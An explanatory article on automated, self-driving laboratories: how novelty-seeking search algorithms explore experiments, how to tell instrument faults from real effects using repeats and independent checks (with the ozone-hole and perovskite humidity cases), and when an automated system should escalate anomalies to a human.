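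The researchers first replayed the search on their 10,000 stored hysteresis loops. Their surrogate model takes a small patch of a microscope image and predicts the score of a loop measured there. Each run began with the same 10 random loops and continued to about 200. One run maximized the area of the loop, a standard physical objective, and the others maximized novelty. Two of the novelty runs also used strategic sampling, which measures densely around one interesting spot but moves to a more remote one at every fifth measurement. Without strategic sampling, a novelty search can keep returning to the same "novel" region because it is still an optimization.

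The researchers then checked how well each run's data could predict the loop area across the whole sample. All the runs started with an error of 0.24:

| What the run maximized | Along the way | Final error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loop area | Fell to 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Novelty, isolation forest | Mostly fell | 0.15 |
| Novelty, nearest neighbors | Mostly fell | 0.16 |
| Isolation forest with strategic sampling | Rose to 0.29 | 0.16 |
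| Nearest neighbors with strategic sampling | Rose to 0.39 | 0.16 |

The run that optimized for loop area made the worst predictions of loop area. It took most of its measurements near the boundaries of strongly responding regions and then predicted large loops in all such places, even though one of those regions responded more strongly than the other. The run found many of the largest loops, so it would have been enough if the laboratory had only wanted a few of them, but its predictions for the rest of the sample were poor.

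In the live experiment, a microscope measured 10 randomly chosen loops on a ferroelectric film, then 90 chosen by the algorithm. The researchers repeated each method at four places on the film, because no two runs could use the same spot. In the runs they show in most detail, the search for loop area went straight to the walls between regions and took almost no data from a large area in one corner. The search for novelty spent much more time there. The variety of the loops jumped early in the novelty runs, and with strategic sampling it jumped again around the 30th measurement, when the search seems to have reached another unfamiliar region.

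This shows that an algorithm can steer a real instrument toward more varied data. It is weaker evidence about discovery, because Bulanadi and colleagues don't report any new physical effect for the software or a person to recognize. They measure variety as the average spread between the curves, which a mixture of strong and weak loops of familiar kinds would also increase.

### The cobalt complexes

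The Glasgow group behind the droplet robot has also reported new compounds from a search of this kind, but the novelty score contributed less to finding them than it first appears. *Automated Library Generation and Serendipity Quantification Enables Diverse Discovery in Coordination Chemistry* (Kowalski, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) describes a search through reactions of small metal clusters, whose products are hard to predict. In each round, a robot prepared 48 mixtures at three temperatures and took a mass spectrum of each product. A mass spectrum shows a peak for each kind of charged fragment, sorted by mass.

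The novelty score has two equally weighted parts. One compares the five strongest peaks in the product with the five strongest in each starting material. The other counts peaks that no starting material has and gives rare peaks more weight. For example, a peak found in 2 spectra counts 36 times as much as one found in 72. The software averages the scores over the three temperatures, fits a Gaussian process to the averages and uses Bayesian optimization to choose the next 48 mixtures.

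The researchers found crystals of three cobalt compounds that contained acetic anhydride, which they had not added. It had apparently formed from acetic acid during the reaction. Some of the crystals also contained fragments that probably came from the solvent. All three compounds seem to be new, and a large database of crystal structures contained only one other metal compound with acetic anhydride, a titanium compound.

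The crystals came from the first round, when the software had no scores to follow and had spread the mixtures evenly over the search space. The chemists recognized the compounds by working out their structures with X-ray diffraction, and those structures did not influence the later rounds. Kowalski and colleagues present the discovery as serendipity that their method "engineers" into the search, but it came mostly from a broad first sample, four days of heating at 90 °C, and people who examined whatever crystallized.

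The score did help later, though less dramatically. The researchers grouped peaks that tend to occur together and treated each group as a sign of a particular mixture of products. The round guided by novelty found more of these groups than a round of random mixtures, although half or more of the new groups appeared in both. In a second set of reactions with several metals, they saw no clear advantage, perhaps because there was less variety to find. One group of peaks matched one of the new cobalt compounds and reappeared in later samples that gave no usable crystals. The software could therefore detect the compound again, but only after people had identified it.

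Kowalski and colleagues acknowledge that averaging scores across temperatures is a weak point. The new compounds crystallized only in the hottest samples. If a mixture scores 0.9 at 90 °C and 0.3 at the two lower temperatures, it averages 0.5, the same as a mixture that scores 0.5 at every temperature.

### Planning for results nobody has seen yet

Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson (2026), in *BEACON*, build uncertainty into the search for novelty. A standard surrogate for a novelty score has an awkward problem, because the score of an old result changes whenever a similar one arrives. BEACON avoids this by modeling the results themselves and calculating novelty afterwards:

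1. Fit Gaussian processes that predict each measured property from the settings.
2. Draw one random function $g$ from those that the model considers plausible. Where the model is uncertain, different draws vary widely.
3. For each untried setting $x$, compare the result $g(x)$ with the results so far, and average its distance to the $k$ nearest of them.
4. Run the experiment with the largest average, and repeat.

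The score in the third step is

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}\left(g(x),\, \mu(x_i^*)\right)$$

where $\mu(x_i^*)$ are the $k$ nearest earlier results. Suppose the earlier results are 48, 50, 52 and 70, and $k$ is 2. If the draw gives 51, 60 and 90 at three untried settings, their scores are 1, 9 and 29, so the algorithm runs the last one.

BEACON compares new results with the surrogate's smoothed estimates instead of the raw readings, so that it doesn't mistake noise for novelty. The smoothing also shrinks real anomalies. With the standard model from the earlier example, BEACON would store the surprising 90 as 64.4. A result of 90 would still count as new, but the model would almost never draw one at that setting, so the possibility of a 90 would rarely lead the algorithm to retest it.

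Tang and colleagues tested BEACON on mathematical functions, simulations and existing datasets. They divided the possible results into regions and counted how many each method reached. Each method started with 20 random experiments and added between 80 and 300 more. On a function where most settings give similar results and the rare results lie far out in the tails, BEACON reached nearly 80% of the regions, while every other method stayed below about 40%. It also did best on three datasets of porous materials that absorb gases, the largest with 98,000 candidates, and reached every region in all three. On three sets of molecules, it covered the widest range of properties.

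In one test, a simulated ball had to reach a goal in a maze. The reward for getting closer was misleading because some routes that made early progress were dead ends. Expected improvement, which optimized for the reward, often failed. BEACON, which searched for new places where the ball could end up without using the reward, was the only method to solve the maze in all 20 trials. So searching for variety can sometimes reach a goal more reliably than optimizing for it, at least when the objective is deceptive.

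None of these tests involved a live laboratory or a new phenomenon. People had defined the regions in advance, so "discovering" one meant getting a result that fit a known category.

BEACON would also struggle to find the isolated spikes that Schrier and colleagues expect of exceptional materials. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that no method guided by a Gaussian process can reliably find a small region in a few experiments if nothing in the data indicates that the region behaves differently. If one setting in a thousand is exceptional and the algorithm does no better than chance, 300 further runs have about a 26% chance of finding one. Tang and colleagues suggest taking a broader initial sample, or exploring more once the search stops reaching new regions.

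### What variety costs

An experiment that looks for something different doesn't refine the best recipe, and it is unclear how much this slows the search for that recipe. Grizou and colleagues compared their algorithm with random recipes but not with an optimizer set to maximize speed. Bulanadi and colleagues measured prediction error and variety, not how quickly each run found the largest loop. Searching for novelty worked better in the maze, but Tang and colleagues designed that maze to be deceptive. On a smooth landscape with a reliable objective, an ordinary optimizer should usually find a good recipe sooner.

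How much a laboratory gives up by exploring also depends on how long each experiment takes. The droplet robot can run about 300 experiments a day, so a campaign of 1,000 takes less than four days. Researchers had to wait four days to measure each batch of hot cobalt reactions, and a laboratory with time for only ten such batches has much more to lose by using some of them to explore.

There is a middle way. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) distinguishes pure novelty search, which ignores the objective, from novelty-augmented optimization, which adds the objective and the novelty score together. A simple version would be

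$$\text{score} = \text{yield} + \lambda \times \text{novelty}$$

where people choose the weight $\lambda$. In the fermentation example, suppose a familiar design has a yield of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.1, while the design that kills the culture has a yield of zero and a novelty of 0.9. The algorithm will favor the deadly design only if $\lambda$ is above 0.75. A small novelty bonus would therefore not have saved the antibiotic, and a large one would also send the algorithm back to cultures that died because a pump failed. (The next section looks at how to tell these apart.)

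### People still choose what counts as different

An algorithm that searches for variety needs a definition of variety, and in all of these studies people supplied it. Grizou and colleagues chose the speed and number of droplets because moving and dividing resemble the behavior of simple living things. They acknowledge that this choice could bias the search and limit what it discovers. If a recipe produced droplets of a strange shape that moved and divided normally, the algorithm would not have counted the result as new. Doerk and colleagues chose the scattering angles, and BEACON's users must choose how to measure the distance between results.

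Adding more properties helps only up to a point. Each one multiplies the possible kinds of result, just as each added setting multiplies the possible combinations, and the kinds soon outnumber the experiments a laboratory can run. Comparing whole spectra or curves avoids the need to list properties, but someone then has to decide which differences are noise, as Bulanadi and colleagues did when they rejected some of their scores. The Glasgow droplet researchers hope that software will eventually identify the important properties from the videos on its own.

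An experiment with a narrow observation space can still reveal an unexpected cause if that cause affects something the robot measures. Nobody had listed temperature as a setting or a result, but the researchers could trace it because it changed the droplets' speed, which the robot measured. If temperature had affected only the droplets' shape, the third repeat would have looked just like the first two in the data.

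## Telling a fault from a new effect

Neither a surprise measure nor a novelty search can identify the cause of an odd result, such as a reading of 90 where the surrogate predicted 50. Scientists have a fairly standard set of checks for this, and it makes sense to run the cheap ones first:

1. Check the instrument by measuring a sample with a known answer. If a reference solution that should read 60 reads 100, the 90 probably doesn't need any new chemistry.
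2. Repeat the run at exactly the same settings with fresh material. An air bubble in a tube seldom turns up twice.
3. Compare the logged conditions of the odd runs with those of ordinary ones. The odd runs might share a reagent batch, a humid week or a corner of the sample tray.
4. Change the suspected cause on purpose and hold everything else constant. If the odd runs came from humid weeks, add water in a dry one.
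5. Measure the result by another method whose errors have a different source. A chemist who calculated the yield from absorbed light could purify the product and weigh it.

Not every field can run all five checks. Astronomers cannot alter a pulsar, so Jocelyn Bell Burnell's colleagues relied on a second telescope. Laboratory researchers can change their samples, and a robot can repeat a run overnight for little more than the cost of the materials.

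### What a repeat is worth

Suppose 2% of a laboratory's anomalies are real effects and the rest are passing faults. A real effect recurs in 90% of repeats, and a passing fault in 10%. By Bayes' rule, each successful repeat multiplies the odds of a real effect by 0.9/0.1, or nine:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ successes} = \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times 9^n$$

| Successful repeats | Probability of a real effect | Real effects left, per 100 anomalies | Faults left |
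| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 2.0 | 98 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 62% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 94% | 1.5 | 0.1 |

If the laboratory drops each anomaly as soon as it fails to recur, checking all 100 takes about 114 runs, most of which are first repeats. Requiring three recurrences in a row also loses about a quarter of the real effects, because an effect that recurs 90% of the time has only a 73% chance of passing.

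The answer depends heavily on the assumed rates. If only one anomaly in a thousand is real, three successful repeats raise the probability that it is real to 42%. A failed repeat is also weaker evidence against a fragile effect. With the original rates, it divides the odds by nine, but if the effect needs some unrecorded condition and recurs only 30% of the time, it cuts them by about a fifth. A laboratory that discards every anomaly after one failed repeat will tend to lose the effects that depend on something it isn't measuring.

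A bigger problem is that some faults recur too. A miscalibrated sensor or a contaminated bottle gives the same wrong result every time. Contamination was among the most common laboratory errors in a review of 423 articles retracted without any finding of misconduct (Casadevall, Steen and Fang, 2014, *Sources of error in the retracted scientific literature*).

If 10 of the 98 faults are persistent and recur 90% of the time, as a real effect does, the probability that the result is a real effect is 9% after one successful repeat, 15% after two and 16.5% after three. More repeats can't raise it above one in six, because they eliminate the passing faults but leave ten persistent faults for every two real effects.

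Suppose a different kind of check confirms a real effect 90% of the time and reproduces a false reading only 5% of the time. One successful repeat followed by one confirmation from this check gives a probability of about 65% that the effect is real, far higher than any number of repeats alone can achieve.

### What scientists do with unexpected results

The rates above are invented, but there is some evidence on how often surprises recur in working laboratories. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar attended and recorded the weekly meetings of leading molecular biology groups at an American university. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, a team that included Dunbar, analyzed 12 of these meetings from three laboratories:

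- The scientists discussed 417 results, and 223 of them (53%) contradicted their predictions.
- They first blamed the method for 196 of the 223, suspecting for example a wrong incubation temperature. For the other 27 they offered a theoretical explanation.
- They followed up 154 of the 223, and the unexpected result came back in 84 cases.
- For those 84, they now gave 51 theoretical explanations and 33 methodological ones.

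Of the surprises that the scientists followed up, 55% recurred, compared with about 12% in the worked example. Part of the reason is that wrong predictions are much more common than discoveries. The scientists may also have chosen to follow up the surprises that looked most solid. They still blamed the method for 39% of the results that recurred, which fits the idea that many faults are persistent, though the counts don't show which explanations were right.

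Fugelsang and colleagues think the initial doubt is reasonable. In interviews after the meetings, the scientists said that methods often go wrong, and that anyone who revised a theory after every odd result would never have a stable one. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they asked 32 students whether a red pill made patients happy. If students had been given a reason to think it couldn't, they at first discounted strong evidence that it did. By the 40th patient, this discount was no longer statistically significant.

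Dunbar, in *How scientists think*, looks more closely at four meetings of one laboratory. They covered 22 expected findings, 18 unexpected ones and 30 from exploratory experiments with no prediction. The group had 176 exchanges about the unexpected findings and 23 about the expected ones, which is nearly ten per unexpected finding and about one per expected finding. Dunbar also reports little attempt to explain the unexpected findings away, which seems to conflict with the figure of 196 out of 223. The laboratory may have been unusual, since Dunbar and a student picked it for having plenty of both kinds of finding. But both reports could also be right, because scientists can suspect the method without dismissing the result, at least if someone then tests the suspicion.

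The scientists pursued surprises that contradicted a core assumption of the field both early and late in a project. When a surprise contradicted only an auxiliary assumption, one a scientist had made to get the experiment to work, they ignored it early in a project but pursued it late.

A standard surrogate model does not represent the core assumptions of chemistry, such as conservation laws. If the numbers were the same, it would give a reading of 90 that broke a conservation law the same weight as one that only exceeded a rough guess.

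### The ozone readings

The ozone hole is a popular warning about software that rejects anomalies. The Lawrence Hall of Science teaching text *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* gives the usual version. NASA's researchers had programmed their computer to ignore satellite readings outside the expected range. They found the low ozone values over Antarctica only when they rechecked their data, after Joe Farman's British team had reported low values measured from the ground.

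Bhartia and McPeters (2018), two of the NASA scientists involved, give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. They explain that the software calculated ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of how much ozone lies overhead. The software flagged values far outside that range because it could not process them reliably.

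In a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990), McPeters says the software flagged ozone readings below 180 units as possibly wrong but never threw data out. Nobody had reported a reliable value that low before 1983, and the instrument took about 50 million measurements a year, some of which were bound to be bad. McPeters calls the popular story that the software deleted the low readings a myth and traces it to a colleague's mistaken answer on a television program.

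The team was about nine months behind, so it did not process the October 1983 readings until the middle of 1984. It then noticed a sudden rise in the number of flags. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the data managers found the problem within hours, and the scientists analyzed it within days.

They suspected the instrument first, because the satellite was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled that out. They then compared its readings with the only ground measurements they had, from a trusted station at the South Pole. The station had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station was wrong, because someone had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

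So the team waited until October 1984, when the station sent new data directly, and this time the data agreed with the satellite's. The team submitted a conference abstract in December 1984, five months before the British paper came out, but did not present the results until August 1985. In *Discovering the ozone hole* (Hansen, 2012), Bhartia recalls that the team had wondered whether the hole was "an instrumental effect" and wanted to be sure it was real.

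The NASA scientists were defending their own record, so their account needs support from other sources. *What did NASA know* (Schmidt, 2017) reconstructs the same sequence and concludes that poor communication between groups did more harm than trust in an algorithm. A reader's comment below the article quotes a much harsher recollection by Farman, who said that NASA had been flagging something like 70% of its October data and that nobody was looking. But even Farman said that NASA knew before the British paper appeared. We can therefore fairly safely reject the claim that the British paper alone sent NASA back to its data, though how quickly anyone acted on the flags is less certain.

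The British team had its own doubts. Jonathan Shanklin, who worked on the ground measurements, recalls in the National Library of Scotland's *Back to the future* that his boss thought the low values might be a one-off. Shanklin went to Halley Station in Antarctica partly to install a new instrument and compare it with the old one. Farman recalled that the station's weather records showed no shift in winds or temperatures while the ozone fell, which counted against moving air as the explanation. In October 1983 Shanklin had written to ask NASA whether its satellite could confirm the low values, but the letter went to a center that did not handle the satellite data.

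The flags worked as an alarm because people noticed how many there were and the software kept the flagged values, as a good outlier filter should. The serious error was in the independent check. In the worked example, when a second method fails to confirm an anomaly, the odds that the effect is real fall by a factor of more than nine, so one bad reference measurement can lead researchers to dismiss a real effect. A self-driving laboratory that cross-checks its instruments automatically runs the same risk, and it should treat a disagreement as a reason to test both instruments.

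### Water in the perovskite record

Chemists working on perovskites could test an explanation by changing their samples, which NASA could not do with the stratosphere. *Using automated serendipity* (Nega, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes how the chemists traced an odd pattern to its cause.

Lead halide perovskites are crystals that researchers hope to use in cheap, efficient solar cells. Sherman, Shekar and colleagues (2020) had developed a robotic method for growing them by inverse-temperature crystallization, in which crystals form as the solution gets hotter. They wanted it to find conditions that produce crystals good enough for X-ray diffraction.

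Over 20 months the robot ran 8,470 of these reactions with lead iodide compounds. The researchers found that crystals formed at different rates depending on the humidity of the surrounding air. This kind of anomaly doesn't show up in any single run. If crystals formed in 30% of dry runs and 40% of humid ones, for example, the difference would be about one standard error with 50 runs of each kind, and could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs of each kind, it would be nearly five standard errors.

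But a correlation with humidity doesn't prove that water is responsible. Over 20 months, room temperature, reagent batches and the condition of the robot can all change along with the seasons. So the researchers had the robot run another 1,296 controlled experiments in which they deliberately added small amounts of water. The effect depended on the compound:

| Lead iodide compound containing | Effect of trace water on crystal formation |
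| --- | --- |
| 4-methoxyphenylammonium | Helps |
| Isopropylammonium | Helps |
| Dimethylammonium | Hinders |
| Acetamidinium | Hinders |

These opposite effects can cancel out when results in a log are averaged across compounds. If water raised the success rate from 30% to 40% for half the compounds and lowered it from 40% to 30% for the rest, the average would be 35% in any weather. To find the effect, someone has to think of splitting the data by compound.

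The researchers also made thin films of all four materials and measured the grains with an electron microscope. Water gave smaller grains with dimethylammonium, which fits crystals starting to form earlier, and larger grains with isopropylammonium, which fits a later start. This supports the conclusion that water affects crystallization differently in different compounds. But it isn't a straightforward replication, because the film experiment measured grain size, while the vial experiment tested whether crystals appeared.

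The robot provided thousands of comparable runs, including failures, and then carried out the test quickly. The statistics showed that humidity and crystal formation were related. Researchers decided the relation was worth pursuing, chose to vary water, and interpreted the results. *Using automated serendipity* is therefore good evidence that automation can expose a hidden variable, but the discovery didn't depend on an optimizer recognizing an anomaly. The discovery also required humidity readings that could be matched to the reactions, and the Glasgow droplet researchers had no equivalent readings for temperature.

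Once a laboratory has identified a hidden variable, it can add it to the search space. The Molecular Foundry (2025) describes AutoBot, a robotic system for making perovskite films that varied humidity, a nuisance in another study, along with three other settings. It sampled less than 1% of more than 5,000 combinations before further experiments stopped adding much to the model. *AI-driven robot enables synthesis-property relation prediction for metal halide perovskites*, a paper on the same work, reports that the robot could make films of comparable quality anywhere from 5% to 25% humidity if it adjusted the time at which it added one of the liquids.

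Controlling the air doesn't remove all the water. Guo, Xiao and colleagues found that lead iodide, one of the raw materials, can contain traces of water, depending on how the manufacturer made the powder. Even a little water speeds up crystallization and makes the solar cells worse. A humidity sensor wouldn't detect this water, but researchers might find the cause by checking a log of reagent batches.

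### Drift and hidden variables

Slow changes in conditions are harder to catch than a single bad batch. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated work on materials such as gels and polymers, lists drifting instruments, aging reagents and changing room conditions as normal features of these laboratories. The same recipe can also give different results depending on the timing and order of the steps. After a failure, the system has to decide whether to retry, adjust the procedure or avoid that region of the search space, and the right choice depends on the cause.

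Immediate repeats are a poor test for drift. If a sensor's readings rise by 0.5% a day, they will be at least 20% too high after 40 days, but two readings taken an hour apart will differ by only about 0.02%. An optimizer makes drift more misleading because it doesn't choose its settings in random order. If it gradually moves from cool reactions to hot ones over those 40 days, the drift will look like a benefit of heat. Repeating an early recipe near the end of the campaign would expose the problem, but an optimizer that uses expected improvement is unlikely to repeat a recipe that gave mediocre results, so people have to schedule such controls separately.

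A loop can also perform well despite a faulty instrument, which makes the fault easier to overlook. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) simulated a laboratory that controls tiny flows of liquid, with measurements that were consistently 20% too high or consistently 20% too low. The best policy that kept updating its model reached the target in about 3.2 measurements on average. A model that was perfect before the error was introduced, but never updated, needed between 5.8 and 7.3.

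This shows that updating helps a loop cope with a constant error, but not that the loop can detect one. The simulation expressed the target on the same faulty scale as the measurements. In a real laboratory, the target is usually a true size. If the instrument reads 20% high and the target is a droplet 100 micrometers wide, the loop will settle on droplets of about 83 micrometers, and every repeat measurement will read 100. Only a reference sample or another instrument would reveal the error.

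Researchers can test how well a laboratory handles such problems by causing them on purpose. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes tests with displaced containers, slipping grippers, overheating, lost communication and altered measurement noise. Researchers would then compare how well systems stop safely, retry or return to an earlier state. These tests would be useful, but a system would score well on them by getting back to normal. To test for discovery as well, researchers could add an unlisted catalyst to a few vials and count how often the system dismisses the improved yield as a fault.

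## When an anomaly should be passed to a person

An automated laboratory can run many of these checks without human help, but someone still has to decide what the results mean. Passing an anomaly to a person for judgment, called escalation, takes up a scientist's time, and most anomalies turn out to be faults. The laboratory therefore needs a rule for when to escalate.

### The basic rule

Suppose an anomaly matters with probability $q$, missing it would cost $L$, and a review costs $C$. Ignoring the anomaly costs $qL$ on average, while a review costs $C$ whatever the anomaly turns out to be. Calling a person is therefore cheaper when

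$$qL > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a review takes one hour and missing a real effect loses the equivalent of 200 hours of laboratory time, an anomaly is worth reviewing when the chance that it is real is at least 1/200, or 0.5%. The laboratory should then accept as many as 199 reviews that find nothing for each one that finds a real effect. In the last section's example, 2% of anomalies were real effects, so ignoring an anomaly would lose four hours on average. That is more than the hour a review takes, so every anomaly would deserve one.

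This rule assumes that the reviewer always recognizes an important anomaly. Elliott Moore, for example, looked at the blinking star in the Crab Nebula and didn't recognize its importance. If reviewers recognize only half of the important anomalies, the threshold doubles to 1%. The rule also treats each anomaly separately, and the next section covers what happens when alerts queue up.

### When to repeat first

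An automatic repeat can save a review. With the last section's rates, a real effect recurs 90% of the time and a passing fault 10%, so only 11.6% of anomalies come back. If the laboratory reviews those and drops the rest, it saves 0.88 hours of review per anomaly. But it also drops a tenth of the real effects, which costs 0.02 × 0.1 × 200, or 0.4 hours. The repeat should therefore come first if it costs less than about 0.48 hours, or 29 minutes. In general, the condition is

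$$C_{repeat} < P(\text{no recurrence})\,C - q\,(1-s)\,L$$

where $s$ is the chance that a real effect recurs. Here are the average costs per anomaly, in hours, for a repeat that takes 15 minutes:

| Situation | Ignore | Review at once | Repeat, and review only if it recurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rates, loss of 200 hours | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Original rates, loss of 1,000 hours | 20.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
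| Fragile effect that recurs 30% of the time, loss of 200 hours | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

With the larger loss or the fragile effect, the anomaly still deserves a review even if a repeat doesn't reproduce it, so running the repeat first can't make the review unnecessary. In *Measurement-Access Risk Frontiers for Autonomous Scientific Control*, Peng (2026) proves a related result for squared-error losses. An extra record, such as a replicate experiment, reduces the risk of a decision only if it changes the best estimate of the quantity the decision depends on. The laboratory may still want to start the repeat while it waits for the reviewer, who will probably ask for one.

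The cost also depends on what the machines repeat. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent choose and interpret measurements of 28 small samples. Most were reactions testing which oxidant produced the largest amount of an orange dye. Each sample contained a known amount of a reference substance. When the researchers replayed the data to test the agent, they told it to treat a measurement as invalid if the reference signal was too weak, retry once, and report the sample as unmeasurable if the retry also failed.

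The replay allowed 15 minutes per measurement, which passes the 29-minute test. But measuring the same sample again checks only the measurement. Checking the reaction would mean running it again, and the reactions took 16 hours, so a chemist could look at the data long before a new one finished.

### The loss is the hard term

A laboratory can measure how long its reviews take and, with enough records, estimate how often odd results recur, but it can't estimate the value of a finding that nobody foresaw. Schrier and colleagues call exceptional materials "black swan events", surprises that people can explain only after the first one has turned up. For example, Roy Plunkett's white powder was worthless as a refrigerant, the only use he had in mind for the cylinder's contents.

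Averaging over past discoveries doesn't solve the problem, because a few of them account for most of the value. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 real effects are worth 10 hours each and the other one is worth a million hours. The average is about 1,010 hours, which puts the threshold at 0.1%. A laboratory that has seen only the ordinary effects would set the threshold at 10%.

Peng's approach doesn't help either, since it calculates the value of a record for a target chosen in advance. If the target is yield and a flask's color has no bearing on yield, a record that the liquid turned bright blue has zero value under this calculation.

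The time lost to a missed fault is easier to estimate. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on monitoring liquid-handling robots, points out that a run can fail without raising an error, and that the bad data then compounds through later model updates. In the last section's example, about 10% of anomalies were persistent faults. If each fault would spoil 20 more hours of work, ignoring an anomaly wastes an average of two hours through these faults alone. A one-hour review would then save more time than it takes, even if the laboratory never discovered anything.

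### Stand-ins for importance

A laboratory has to rank the remaining anomalies by something it can measure. A novelty score doesn't require an objective, but it tends to favor noisy measurements. The size of the effect is simple to calculate, but ranking by it would have put the first pulsar very low, because its signal took up only half a centimeter of chart.

Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design*, score a measurement by how sharply it differs from those at nearby settings. They based the score on conversations with staff and users at a Brookhaven X-ray facility about where experts choose to measure. For measurement $i$, with settings $x_i$ and result $y_i$, it is

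$$U_i = \sum_j \text{dist}(y_i, y_j)\,\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{dist}(x_i, x_j)}{h_i}\right)^2\right]$$

where $h_i$ is the distance to the nearest other setting. If five evenly spaced settings give 50, 50, 90, 50 and 50, the 90 scores 59, its neighbors 24 and the end points 5. In simulations, choosing measurements by this score mapped the boundaries between materials with roughly a tenth of the error of a regular grid. As a trigger for alerts it has an obvious weakness, because the 90 scores 59 whether it is a new material or a glitch. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that the score can overvalue noise.

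Conflict with theory is closer to what scientists mean by importance. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a research agent that pauses for human input when its findings contradict each other on the main hypothesis, when the next steps lead in incompatible directions, or when the user's question is ambiguous. But conflict with theory raises the loss $L$ from missing an anomaly and lowers the probability $q$ that the anomaly is real. If a reading that appears to break a conservation law would matter 100 times as much as an ordinary surprise but is 100 times less likely to be correct, $qL$ is the same for both.

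A laboratory can also reserve a fixed share of its reviews for unexplained results chosen at random, whatever their score. Schrier and colleagues recommend spending a fraction of experiments on random actions, and the same logic applies to reviews. Suppose a laboratory has 40 unexplained anomalies a week and picks two at random for review. A one-off event has a 5% chance of being picked, but an effect that turns up in 20 separate weeks has a 64% chance of being reviewed at least once. The random sample also shows how often the other rules miss something. A sensible policy would probably choose most reviews by score and a small share at random.

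### Training a model to hand over cases

Researchers can train a model to recognize which cases a person would judge better, instead of writing rules for this. The approach is called learning to defer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) use samples of an expert's decisions to jointly train a classifier that gives answers and a rejector that determines when to ask the expert instead. The training penalty counts the model's mistakes when it answers and the expert's mistakes, plus any added penalty for asking, when it defers. Mozannar and Sontag show that this reduces to ordinary learning with unequal penalties, where "ask the expert" is in effect one more answer the model can give.

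A system can learn when to refer anomalies to an expert if it has plenty of examples of each kind of case, but true discoveries are almost absent from any laboratory's records. Suppose an archive holds 2,000 anomalies, two of which were discoveries. A model that labels every anomaly a fault is right 99.9% of the time. If the expert is right 95% of the time, a system trained for accuracy will never refer anomalies to the expert.

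Penalizing a missed discovery more than an unnecessary review helps, but not enough. If a review takes one hour and missing a discovery loses 200, never asking a person loses 400 hours over the whole archive, while always asking takes 2,000. Asking saves time only for a group of anomalies in which more than one in 200 is a discovery, and two examples are too few to identify such a group, especially if the next discovery resembles neither.

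Ruling out a type of anomaly also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of anomalies of that type are discoveries, a laboratory would have to review about 600 of them and find no discoveries. It would have to start over for each unfamiliar type. The records are probably biased too, since an anomaly that nobody followed up may well be labeled a fault, and a model trained on those labels would learn to repeat the mistake.

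*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses the imbalance that arises when a few experts are the best choice for most cases, not the rarity of discoveries. It also mentions oversampling, the usual remedy for rare classes. Copying two discoveries 500 times would increase their weight in training but add no information about what a third might look like.

Learning to defer is better suited to common ambiguities, such as whether a weak signal means a failed reaction or a failed measurement. A laboratory could also train a model only on known faults and pass any anomaly the model can't explain to a person. Suppose that, out of 100 anomalies, the model correctly explains 90 of the 98 faults and leaves both real effects unexplained. Real effects then make up 20% of the remaining anomalies, far above the 0.5% threshold. The danger is that the model will misclassify a real effect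 as a familiar fault.

### Responses short of stopping

Calling a person doesn't have to mean stopping the experiment. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recommends accepting low-risk decisions automatically and keeping human approval for safety-critical actions and judgment calls. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes a system for computational materials research, has a separate category of intervention for conflicts or uncertainties that the system cannot justify resolving by itself. For a physical laboratory, it makes sense to have five levels of response:

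| Response | When it makes sense | Documented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | The raw data is safe and waiting costs little | Liu and colleagues' agent flagged a low-quality sample |
| Repeat | A repeat is cheap and could save a review | In *La Agente Óptima*, Müller and colleagues' agent retries a failed droplet measurement up to twice, then logs it as missing |
| Branch | The effect may be real, and the main campaign can continue | Wang and colleagues' policy splits the data and samples both branches, so far in simulation |
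| Notify | A person's judgment could change the next step | Müller and colleagues' software flags zero yields and missing peaks |
| Pause | Continuing would waste material or destroy evidence | The same software halts after five such results in a row |

Pausing can waste hours of instrument time when nobody is around. In Liu's campaign, the longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analyzed 16 results. Pausing at the start of that stretch would have left the instrument idle throughout. If there was a 10% chance that a persistent fault would ruin everything measured overnight, continuing would have wasted less than an hour of instrument time on average. It would have been better for the agent to set the odd sample aside, continue, and leave a message for the researcher to read in the morning.

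Five failures in a row are stronger evidence of a broken instrument, but how strong depends on the chemistry. Müller and colleagues' agent got zero yield in two of 23 experiments on a light-driven reaction. If failures were independent, the chance of five in a row during a campaign with that failure rate would be about one in ten thousand. In a campaign that people directed on the same reaction, 27 of 50 experiments gave zero yield, which puts the chance at about two in three. The five-failure rule would probably have halted a working laboratory in that campaign.

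The retry and halt rules in both laboratories respond only to failures, so an unexpectedly high yield would not trigger them. Liu and colleagues also say they have not yet tested a campaign that pauses for human review when a predefined condition is met.

### Hazards come first

The same arithmetic applies to hazards, but the laboratory should stop the experiment before looking for the cause. If stopping takes two hours and an accident would close the laboratory for 2,000 hours, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of an accident is above 0.1%, even before counting injuries. The system should not repeat the experiment automatically, because running an overheating reaction again could cause the accident.

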